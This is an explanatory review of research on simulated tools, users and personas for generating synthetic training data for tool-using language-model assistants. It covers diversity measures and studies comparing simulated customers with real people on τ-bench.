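τ-bench's tools are real programs, and somebody had to write them. A model can stand in for a tool by reading its description and inventing a plausible reply, which makes new tools almost free. The danger is that the model forgets what it invented. It might date the jacket order 3 May at the first lookup and 20 May at the second, and a student trained on the result would learn to carry on regardless.

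One simple remedy is to keep a list of earlier calls and their replies. Lyu and colleagues put this list in the tool simulator's prompt so that equivalent calls get the same answer. The list averaged about 30 entries per task. Using a larger model as the simulator did not improve the student model.

StateGen, a system that Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026) describe in *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, goes further. Developed at PayPal, it has four roles: a user simulator, an assistant, a tool simulator and a judge. A further model, the state manager, keeps a structured record of the simulated world. At step t, the assistant makes a call aₜ, and the two models respond in turn:

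rₜ ~ M_tool(T, Sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Sₜ = M_state(Sₜ₋₁, aₜ, rₜ)

The tool simulator M_tool writes a reply rₜ based on the tool's description T, the call and the previous state Sₜ₋₁. The state manager M_state then updates the state. A fact may enter the state only if it was in the initial scenario or a tool with permission to change records created it. If the state contains no refund, a tool that looks for one must return an error.

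StateGen gives the user simulator a persona of 23 values. Six are demographic, such as age bracket and language proficiency. Twelve are traits such as patience and politeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and five are emotions that depend on the scenario. For example, a disputed payment raises frustration by 0.25 and lowers trust by 0.20. StateGen adds a little random noise to each trait (a standard deviation of 0.08) and then converts it to "low", "medium" or "high" before writing the prompt, so the prompt is less precise than the scores. A patience of 0.5 becomes "medium" about 96% of the time.

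The judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 on eight criteria:

- whether the assistant achieved the user's goal
- whether it used the right tools
- whether it invented tool calls or results
- the quality of its reasoning
- whether it reasoned from invented facts
- how well it communicated
- whether it contradicted itself
- how it handled errors

The 49,331 conversations scored an average of 9.66 for not inventing tool calls or results, but only 5.52 for achieving the goal. Khedar and colleagues credit the state manager with the high score. This is doubtful, because the criterion covers inventions by the assistant, while the state manager is meant to stop inventions by the tool simulator. The judge is given the transcript and the expected final state, but not the state at each step, so it could easily mistake a made-up tool reply for a real one. Khedar and colleagues also ran no comparison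 without the state manager.

The paper's evidence that the data is useful is also weak. Conversations from a separate set of 20 scenarios scored lower on every criterion than those from the training scenarios, which Khedar and colleagues take as a sign that the data does not encourage memorisation. But they trained no student model on either set, so the gap may only mean that the 20 scenarios were harder. They acknowledge that nobody has compared the judge's scores with human ratings, and that the state manager is a language model and can make mistakes.

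*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured how often simulated tools go wrong. The researchers used models to invent 85,447 tools, such as a calculator for option prices, in 100 fields. For each call, a simulator checks that the inputs are valid, then writes a reply that fits the current state. To test the simulator, the researchers had it imitate 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are real programs. It matched the real result in 151 of 161 calls, or 94%. On SynthTools' own tools, it was right in 97% of 698 calls.

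If each simulated reply has a 94% chance of being correct, a trajectory with seven calls has about a one-in-three chance of containing a wrong reply. The true chance is probably lower, because many of the test calls were deliberately faulty, the simulator matched 14 of the 20 tools perfectly, and most mismatches occurred because it checked things in a different order than the real program. The researchers also had a judge model stress-test every tool and discarded the 13.5% that failed more than once.

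Qwen3 models trained on the resulting trajectories improved on all the tool-use tests that Castellani and colleagues ran, including some with real tools. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 43.2% to 53.8% on the part of the Berkeley leaderboard that uses live services. Each model was compared with itself before this training, so other tool-use data might have helped as much.

### What the checks catch and what they miss

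Comparing database states detects refunds that the rules forbid, returns of the wrong item and steps the assistant forgot. It also detects when an assistant announces a refund without making one, which a reader of the transcript could overlook. It cannot detect a broken rule that doesn't change the final database. For example, τ-bench's shop requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but the database looks the same whether or not the assistant asked.

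The stored answer can also be wrong. SynthTools gives an example of a verifiable task in which a customer returns two products with defective screens and requests an exchange. The stored answer is to refund $649.48 and put both defective units back into stock. An assistant that exchanged the products or kept the defective units out of stock would fail the check.

A state check passes a conversation as long as the assistant does the right thing, even if the simulated customer is implausible, such as a shopper who recites a ten-digit order number from memory and thanks the assistant for refusing a refund. Filtering may even favour such customers. When a customer misremembers the order or leaves halfway through, the task is often left unfinished, and the program then deletes the trajectory. Measuring how much this distorts the data requires real people in the customer's role, as in some later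 studies.

Making the simulated customer more dependable can have the same effect. In APIGen-MT, the customer model drafts four candidates for each message, rates them and sends the best one. It is told to give low ratings to unhelpful replies such as "I don't remember", which real customers often say. When Prabhakar and colleagues used this customer in τ-bench's shop, GPT-4o's average rose from 62.8 to 67.0 and its results varied much less between runs. The largest student's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 4.3 points to 1.8, so more than half of that lead depended on which simulated customer the models served.

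Judge models can look for some faults that a state check misses. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) relies on a judge alone to filter trajectories in which a main assistant delegates steps to others and decides which files and tools they may use. The judge rejected 1,542 of 4,413 trajectories, or 35%. The most common fault was a wrong or incomplete result (895 cases), but the judge also found 385 trajectories that did not read like normal problem-solving, a fault that comparing databases would not have revealed. Students trained on the judge's selection did better than those trained on randomly chosen trajectories.

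The model that judged what looks natural, GLM-5.2, had also written the trajectories. A second model, GPT-6 Sol, agreed with it on 91 of 100 decisions, so the choice between these two models matters little. Both could still share a wrong idea of how people behave.

### Simulated data in developers' models

Developers of large models now use this loop routinely. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes two simulators. One produced 161,608 examples of single tasks that need several steps. The other produced 177,375 examples in which a simulated user gradually reveals a larger goal, over an average of three turns. Upstage reports that a model trained on this simulated data alone scored 60 points on τ²-bench without dedicated reinforcement learning.

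That figure is hard to reconcile with the finished model's scores of 52.4 on the airline tasks, 55.6 on telecom and 59.3 on the shop. The finished model had gone through reinforcement learning, partly on simulated tool tasks. Either the two measurements used different settings, or the later training made the model worse at using tools.

Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* trains its assistant inside simulated digital lives that are partly fixed and partly improvised. A search of a list of software issues returns entries that already exist in the simulated world, while a message to a contact gets a reply that a model writes to suit that person's profile. Generated rubrics define success for each task. APIGen-MT keeps or drops a conversation whole, but when Meta's assistant reaches its goal despite a bad tool call, Meta keeps the trajectory and excludes the bad call from training. The supervised fine-tuning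 also included human-generated data, so the model's scores do not show how much the simulation contributed.

Lyu and colleagues found that the technical reports for Qwen3, LongCat, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2 also describe synthetic data as the core of reinforcement learning for tool use. None of these developers released the data or described in detail how they made it, so outsiders cannot check how often the simulated users and tools went wrong or what the filters removed.

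## How much variety simulated agents add

Personas, extra agents and a memory of earlier outputs are meant to stop a model from repeating itself. How well they work depends partly on how variety is measured, and two measures can give conflicting results for the same dataset.

### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of variety is the duplicate rate, the share of examples that repeat another one exactly or almost exactly. It misses repeats in which only details such as names and order numbers have changed.

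The distinct n-gram score measures variety in shorter stretches of text. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and the score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. If half the customers begin with "I recently purchased a jacket", the score drops. It also drops as a dataset grows, because common phrases recur, so scores are only comparable between datasets of about the same size.

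Mean embedding similarity also catches paraphrases. A program turns each text i into an embedding zᵢ and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs:

(2 / n(n−1)) Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ), for i < j

Two texts with nearly the same meaning have a similarity score close to 1. The average score doesn't show how the texts are distributed, because two tight clusters far apart can have the same mean similarity as texts scattered evenly.

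The Vendi score turns the similarities into an effective number of different texts. Put the similarity of every pair into an n × n matrix K, with 1s on the diagonal because each text is identical to itself. The eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n add up to 1 and describe how the variation divides among independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all n texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and the score is 1. If the texts have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

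*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 open models' answers to 390 prompts in 13 languages with about three answers per prompt written by human volunteers. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different people.

If there are four answers and every pair has similarity s, K/4 has one eigenvalue of (1 + 3s)/4 and three of (1 − s)/4.

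| Who wrote the four answers | s | Large eigenvalue | Each small eigenvalue | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, four times | 0.857 | 0.893 | 0.036 | 1.6 |
| Four different models | 0.750 | 0.813 | 0.063 | 2.0 |
| Four different people | 0.657 | 0.743 | 0.086 | 2.3 |

Even four people score only 2.3, because they are all answering the same question. The top and bottom rows compare one model with several people, which is uneven, since one person who answered the same question four times would probably repeat a good deal too. Davey and colleagues chose this comparison deliberately, because many people consult the same model. It is also useful to a developer who wants to replace a group of annotators with a single model. A fairer comparison is between different models, which score 2.0, and different people, who score 2.3.

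All these measures can count nonsense as variety. The smallest Gemma models looked very diverse in Japanese and Basque, but only because their answers had broken down into incoherent strings of characters.

### Memory of earlier outputs

Simulations can get variety from different personas, different base models, a memory of what they have already produced, and agents that react to one another. Most projects change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which one adds the variety.

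*METASYNTH*, a system by Riaz, Bhabesh and colleagues (2025), combines memory with changing roles. One instance of Claude 3 Sonnet acts as a supervisor. To produce a finance document, it has one agent extract keywords from real texts and then has a writer agent, such as a "Fintech Entrepreneur", write about them. A third agent summarises the document, and a fourth compares the summary with those of earlier documents. If the new document is too similar, the supervisor obtains more keywords and switches to a different writer, such as a "Venture Capitalist". The agents communicate only through the supervisor.

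The researchers compared this with a fixed prompt, or template, containing five real documents as examples. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote both sets. The table also includes real web pages about finance from Common Crawl, a large web archive.

| Measure | Template | MetaSynth | Real web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio (lower is more varied) | 3.67 | 3.15 | 2.74 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.062 |
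| Mean distance between documents | 0.196 | 0.205 | 0.304 |
| Mean distance to the nearest document | 0.090 | 0.138 | 0.236 |

MetaSynth's documents repeat fewer words and have fewer close neighbours, but their average distance from one another rose by only 4%. Riaz and colleagues conclude that the data approach the diversity of the text used for pretraining, which somewhat overstates the results in the last two rows. They also found that the finance documents repeatedly covered cryptocurrency and a few other fashionable topics.

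The training results are more encouraging. The researchers continued the pretraining of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on an equal mix of real and synthetic documents. Its average score on finance tests was 63.4 before this training, 63.2 after training with template documents, and 65.2 after training with MetaSynth documents. In biomedicine, the corresponding scores were 52.9, 50.5, and 55.0. The paper reports larger gains from mixtures that also contain questions and answers, which the template set lacked.

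Memory alone cannot explain the difference, because the template prompt also included earlier documents and an instruction to write something distinct. The explicit comparison of summaries, the new keywords or the changing writers might be responsible, but Riaz and colleagues did not test these parts separately. The more varied method was also slower, taking about 3.6 minutes per document on a single processor thread, compared with a few seconds with a template.

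*GENESISFUNC* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which generates conversations with tool calls, tests memory more directly. Its memory agent labels each finished conversation by its context and tells the generator to choose a context it has not used yet. For instance, after a conversation that uses a mathematical tool for the geometry of a building, the next might use the same tool to calculate years. When the researchers removed this agent and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the resulting data, the model's accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard fell markedly. This is good evidence that the memory agent was useful, but the experiment measured accuracy, not how much variety the agent added. The training conversations also used the leaderboard's own tools, though not its test questions.

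Beyond a certain point, more conversations cannot replace new contexts. Xu and colleagues found that raising the number of conversations per tool from one to five produced a substantial gain, but raising it from five to ten produced only a modest one.

### Asking for twenty at once

Asking for twenty examples in a single prompt also gives a model a memory, and takes much less compute than simulating agents. When the model writes the twentieth example, the other nineteen are still in its context.

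El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, tested this on software requirements, sentences that specify what a program must do. GPT-4.1 nano wrote 500 examples per category, either one or twenty per prompt. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on these examples and tested it on real requirements. The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of items a classifier assigns to a category that belong there with the share of the category's items that it finds.

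| Task | One per prompt | Twenty per prompt | Human-written training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it about security? | 0.325 | 0.763 | 0.685 |
| Is it about quality? | 0.430 | 0.590 | 0.688 |
| Is it functional? | 0.365 | 0.425 | 0.845 |
| Which defect does it have? | 0.414 | 0.526 | 0.372 |

The gains ranged from 6 to 43.8 percentage points, and mean embedding similarity fell by 22 to 28%. The largest gain is less impressive than it looks because the starting score was so low. A classifier that always answered "not security" would score about 0.49 on this weighted F1. On the functional task, even the classifier trained on batches of twenty did slightly worse than always giving the same answer would. Simulated data outperformed human data on defects because the human dataset had only 131 examples across six categories, and the researchers had to reserve 30% of them for testing.

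Still, this is a large improvement for a change of a few words, and it cuts the number of model requests by a factor of twenty. A multi-agent simulation should beat it before anyone attributes the variety to its agents. MetaSynth, GenesisFunc and MATRIX were not compared with it.

El-Hajjami and Salinesi then tried to increase diversity further. One model instance wrote examples, another criticised them, and the system revised the prompt to maximise the distance between embeddings. Phrases repeated less often on all four tasks. F1 rose by 32.5 points on the functional task and by 1.9 on quality, but it fell by 4.5 on security and 7.8 on defects. A prompt that maximises differences can apparently produce examples that are less relevant to the classifier's task.

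### More models and more conversation

An alternative is to use several base models, since their developers trained them on different data. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 35 models from nine providers write comments on YouTube videos. They compared these comments with more than a million that people had left in 2018 and 2019, before chatbots could have written them.

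For each video, the researchers generated comments using either one model or about 15, with or without aspects to write about. An aspect could be a topic, such as a phone's technical specifications, or a manner, such as a short joke for fans. Human comments were the most varied in every respect. One model with aspects produced more variety in meaning and vocabulary than many models without them, and about as much as many models with them. In tone, including sentiment, humour and sarcasm, many models without aspects came closest to human variety. Changing a single model's sampling settings made almost no difference.

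The first few extra models brought most of the gain in variety, and models from the same provider resembled one another more than models from different providers did. Small sets of synthetic comments could match or exceed the variety of human comments, but larger sets fell behind. A developer who inspects only twenty comments could therefore greatly overestimate the variety of a dataset of twenty thousand.

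One weakness is that the aspects came from clusters of the real comments on the same video, so the models received a summary of what they had to reproduce. Tripto and colleagues also had a model propose the aspects for newer videos, and the gap between the models' comments and human comments stayed about the same.

The extra variety hardly affected how well trained classifiers performed. BERT classifiers were trained on each set to recognise emotions, then tested on human comments. Their average F1 was 0.64 after training on human comments, 0.63 with one model's comments, 0.62 with many models' and 0.64 with aspects, whether from one model or many. Adding synthetic comments to human ones gave 0.66. In a separate task, models classified the political stance of comments about as well with synthetic examples in the prompt as with human ones, although several language models had supplied that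 task's labels.

None of these commenters read one another's comments, so the experiment does not test whether interaction adds variety. Direct evidence on interaction comes mainly from MATRIX, whose instructions became somewhat more varied when similar agents communicated. In SafeTalkCoach's simulated family conversations, interaction coincided with less variety. Of the possible sources of variety, interaction has the weakest support.

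### Persona collapse

A developer can easily generate a million personas to add variety, but the same model has to play them all, and they tend to behave alike. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this tendency persona collapse in *The Chameleon's Limit*.

They combined 26 attributes, including age, country, politics and hobbies, into 1,144 personas. Eight models then answered a 44-question personality test as each persona, and the researchers compared the results with answers from 2,058 people in the United States. They used three measures:

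- **Coverage** starts from a small neighbourhood around each real person's answers and is the share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one simulated person.
- **Uniformity** is about 0.5 when the answers scatter at random and approaches 1 when they form clumps.
- **Complexity** estimates the number of independent dimensions in which neighbouring answers vary.

| Who answered | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
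|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama with extra training on literary characters, chose the neutral answer 83.7% of the time, so training a model specifically for role-play made its simulated population less varied. Raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 added little coverage or complexity, which suggests that collections as large as Persona Hub may add less variety than their size implies.

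Models that followed their personas closely seemed to exaggerate them. Qwen3-32B ranked personas with "high" and "low" traits in nearly the right order, but separated the two groups by 13.7 standard deviations on average. Personality researchers would call a difference of 2 huge. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody had assigned the real people a high or low level, but a gap this large still suggests caricature. When the models introduced themselves in character, they mentioned their gender 89% of the time and their social class only 23% of the time.

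The personas were random combinations of attributes and did not describe the people in the American sample, which may explain some of the missing coverage. It can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-32B's answers also formed separate clumps when it played the profiles of the real respondents. Xiao and colleagues tested mostly small models and no general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The collapse also depends on the task, as CoSER-Llama-8B used the widest range of answers of any model when judging moral dilemmas.

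Giving personas richer descriptions may make them less varied. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) began with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style and further background. They asked every persona the same questions and recorded the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it answers. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the mean distance between personas' hidden states fell from 14.38 to 5.90 as the descriptions grew. Rewording a persona or lengthening it without new attributes did not produce the same steady decline, so the added attributes themselves seem to matter.

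These are distances between internal states, and texts could in principle remain varied while the states move closer together. However, the results of the paper's behavioural tests are consistent with the distances. Personas with just an age and a gender predicted whether companies' social media posts would get high or low engagement with 61.8% accuracy, against 52.7% for detailed, model-generated customer profiles. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that some combinations, such as education with gender, worked much better than others. Adding income or political identity often made the simulation worse.

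### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Combining different models would not help much either if they gave much the same answers, as Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) claim in *Artificial Hivemind*. The researchers sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from WildChat users. In 79% of cases, the mean similarity between a single model's answers exceeded 0.8. Between different models, mean similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the identical motto for a social media page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." In the paper's best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and their answers appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

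Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a proper baseline. In the original paper, Jiang and colleagues compare it with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. They describe this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline, and any two sensible answers to the same request would exceed it.

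The reanalysis instead compares answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor about a river and one about a thief who steals hours. Their median similarity is 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of these pairs exceed 0.8, depending on how the researchers separate the ideas. In one of the original experiments, 61.2% of all pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8. This is two to three times the share in the reanalysis, so the effect is smaller against the stricter baseline but still present.

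Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers about time. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, and the answers look even more alike than it suggested. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics the reanalysis tested, so it was an unusually favourable example for showing similarity.

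People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might do so nearly as often. Neither paper measured this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

The multilingual comparison by Davey and colleagues supplies much of the missing baseline. Different models resembled one another more than different people did in 12 of 13 languages, with Basque as the exception. Overall similarity was 0.750 between models and 0.657 between people. Those figures come from other prompts and only from open models, whose answers were about four times as long as the human ones. The researchers ruled out length as the cause of the similarity within one model, but did not repeat that check between models. Models probably do resemble one another moderately more than people do, though the raw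 scores of 0.8 exaggerate the difference. Mixing models is still worthwhile, but four models add less variety than four people.

The reanalysis also tested whether better prompts increase variety. Telling models to write as a poet who avoids clichés raised the effective rank of each model's answers, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, from 17.4 to 28.9. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. Much of the measured variety may have been new wording for the same ideas.

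### Variety and coverage

A dataset can be varied and still leave out most of what real people do. In the clearest case, MiniMax-M2-Her's simulated people were evenly spread and varied in more dimensions than real ones, but they came close to only 6% of the real respondents. In the YouTube experiment, using many models without aspects broadened the range of tones but matched the proportions in human comments less closely than using aspects did. Synthetic data can also be as varied as human data and still produce a worse model when used for training.

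In the jacket-return example, the developer cannot tell from the Vendi score of the simulated conversations that no simulated customer sends a photo instead of an order number. To notice that omission, the developer needs a record of what real customers did.

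## How simulated people differ from real ones

Simulated data can have three kinds of grounding. Factual grounding keeps the data consistent with facts or with the state of tools, such as a database of orders. Behavioural grounding makes each simulated person talk and decide the way real individuals do. Population grounding makes each kind of behaviour about as common among the simulated people as it is in a real population.

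Factual grounding does not guarantee behavioural or population grounding, since a simulated customer can pass a database check and still be implausible. Behavioural grounding does not guarantee population grounding either. Suppose a developer modelled ten thousand simulated customers on one real customer, an impatient man who types three words at a time. Each conversation would be believable on its own, but together they would suggest that all the shop's customers are impatient. To find such faults, researchers have to put real people in the customer's place and compare them with the simulated customers.

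### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared real people with language models as customers in all 165 tasks of τ-bench, where a model normally plays the customer. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each participant read a customer's instruction, played that customer in a chat with an assistant based on GPT-5.2, and then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks with the same assistant. Of these models, 18 were proprietary, 9 were open, and 4 were specially trained to simulate users or to sound human.

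To measure the sim-to-real gap, the difference between results with simulated users and with real ones, the researchers devised the User-Sim Index. It averages six scores out of 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE)) / 6

D1 to D4 describe behaviour, and each averages several simple measurements. If a measurement is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

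For example, GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

Eval compares survey ratings. The model rates the same conversations as the participants, and the score falls with the average distance between the two sets of ratings. ECE, the expected calibration error, compares how often the assistant succeeds. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculate

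ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|,

where n_b of the N tasks are at level b, and the two p's are the assistant's success rates with the simulator and with people.

| Component | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, communication style | message length, politeness, dashes, repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| D2, information | how much the customer reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
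| D3, clarification | doubt, certainty, questions, objections | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| D4, reaction to errors | emotion, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Eval | survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| 100 × (1 − ECE) | the assistant's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| **USI** | the average of all six | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

People do not score 100 because their column compares the three groups of participants with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator, scored 16.7 points below people. About seven of those points come from communication style, about four from survey ratings, and less than one from the assistant's success rate. The index may therefore be too harsh for a developer who only wants a realistic success rate. It is also too lenient about population grounding, which it tests much less well than behavioural grounding. D1 to D4 compare averages, so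 a simulator whose customers were all moderately polite could match a crowd in which some people are effusive and others are rude.

More capable models were not reliably better simulators. The index rose with general capability only among OpenAI's models, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while its much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Special training did not help either, as the four specialised models scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

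### An easier customer

In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, beginning with "Sure!", and volunteered that it could not remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the participant needed eight. In an airline task, the assistant found the wrong booking. The participant objected and repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised and told the assistant to add three bags to a booking for the wrong trip.

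The researchers picked these examples to illustrate their findings, but the averages show similar differences. GPT-4o changed its plan or request in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people, and expressed uncertainty twice as often. Simulators also differ from one another. UserLM-8B, one of the specialised models, rarely hesitated and averaged 4.8 names, numbers and other identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people. The evidence on reactions to errors is weaker than the examples suggest, because D4 counts emotion and accusations in all messages, including those where the assistant had made no mistake.

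The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". Even the human figure may be a little higher than it would be in a real shop, because the researchers kept only conversations that a GPT-5 judge accepted as careful role-play.

The models also gave higher ratings than people in the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher than people did on a scale from 1 to 3, though it rated task success slightly lower. τ-bench's own check also agreed poorly with the participants' ratings. Of the conversations that failed the check, participants considered 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they considered a third unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some participants may have been wrong, since nobody had told them what the database should contain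 at the end.

### Which people the simulator resembles

Zhou's participants all lived in the United States, and 89% spoke mainly English. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues also recruited people in India, Kenya and Nigeria for *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used τ-bench's shop tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant.

Before people were involved, four models each played the customer. The assistant's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of simulator alone moved the result by about nine points. A developer who tested two assistants with different simulators could easily mistake this gap for a difference in the assistants' quality.

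To choose tasks for the human study, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant. They picked three tasks for each possible number of successful runs, from zero to five. Most groups had about 40 participants, who completed four tasks each. In the United States, the researchers compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The calibration error in the table is the ECE in percentage points.

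| Participants | Success rate (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The assistant succeeded 50.0% of the time with the simulated customer. Its success rate was almost the same with real speakers of Standard American English, but more than ten points lower with real speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Every AAVE speaker in the study was Black and every Standard American English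 speaker was White, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from wording alone.

The evidence on Indian English is weaker. Indian participants' success rate was only slightly below the simulator's, and differences between countries were not statistically significant. Calibration error was as high for Indian participants as for young AAVE speakers, but 40 people doing four tasks each gives only about 27 conversations per level of difficulty. With so few, even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly seven points by chance.

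The reasons for failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the failures with simulated customers and 62.2% of those with people. A developer who studies only simulated failures will see many mistakes by the assistant but too few cases where a customer misunderstood something or answered only part of a question.

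### Whether simulation flatters the assistant

The two studies seem to disagree about whether simulation makes the assistant look better or worse than it is. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it makes the assistant look better. Seshadri and colleagues found the same on moderately hard tasks, where the simulated customer had succeeded in three of five runs (60%) and Americans succeeded 39.0% of the time. But simulation made the assistant look worse on the hardest tasks, where the simulated customer had never succeeded and Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time.

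However, the method makes this second result almost inevitable. The hardest tasks are defined as those the simulated customer failed five times out of five, so its success rate there is zero and any success by a person counts as an underestimate. A simulated customer with a long-run success rate of 30.8% would still fail five times in a row 16% of the time (0.692⁵). Among 115 shop tasks, some would probably land in the hardest group by chance. Zhou's study largely avoids this problem because it defines difficulty by the average over all simulators.

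Across all levels, Americans succeeded 45.2% of the time and the simulated customer 50.0%, so this study also suggests that simulation overstates the assistant's performance. The gap is about five points here and up to fourteen in the other study. The two studies used different assistants, simulators, tasks and participants, so there is no reason to expect the same number. Simulation usually overstates performance, but a particular simulator can be right on average for a particular group.

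Customers simulated by more recent models may overstate the assistant's success rate even more. In *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash played τ-bench's customers. The assistant succeeded in 82.4 to 84.4% of the tasks with these simulated customers, compared with 63.6% with people. But Zhou's study measured the same 63.6% with a GPT-5.2 assistant, while *MIMESIS* used a GPT-5.5 assistant. If *MIMESIS* reused the older figure, part of the gap of 19 to 21 points is due to a better assistant.

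All of these comparisons use people who were playing a role. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) criticizes earlier work for this and compares simulated customers with real purchases instead. Paid participants have a script and a reason to finish, whereas real shoppers can leave at any time. Role-players may therefore behave more like the simulators than real customers do, so the measured gaps may understate the real ones.

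### Pushback in real conversations

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares simulated users with real people who were not acting. It uses WildChat conversations in which the user stated an opinion and the assistant then clearly challenged or endorsed it. Several current models were given each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. GPT-6.1 Sol then judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back, for example by disputing the assistant's answer.

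| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge (%) | Pushback after an endorsement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8 | 25.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0 | 33.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 23.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5 | 7.1 |

Four of the five simulators pushed back more than people did, whereas the simulated customers in τ-bench pushed back less. These simulators use newer models and hold ordinary chats, and either difference could explain the result. Developers can't assume that every simulated user is too agreeable.

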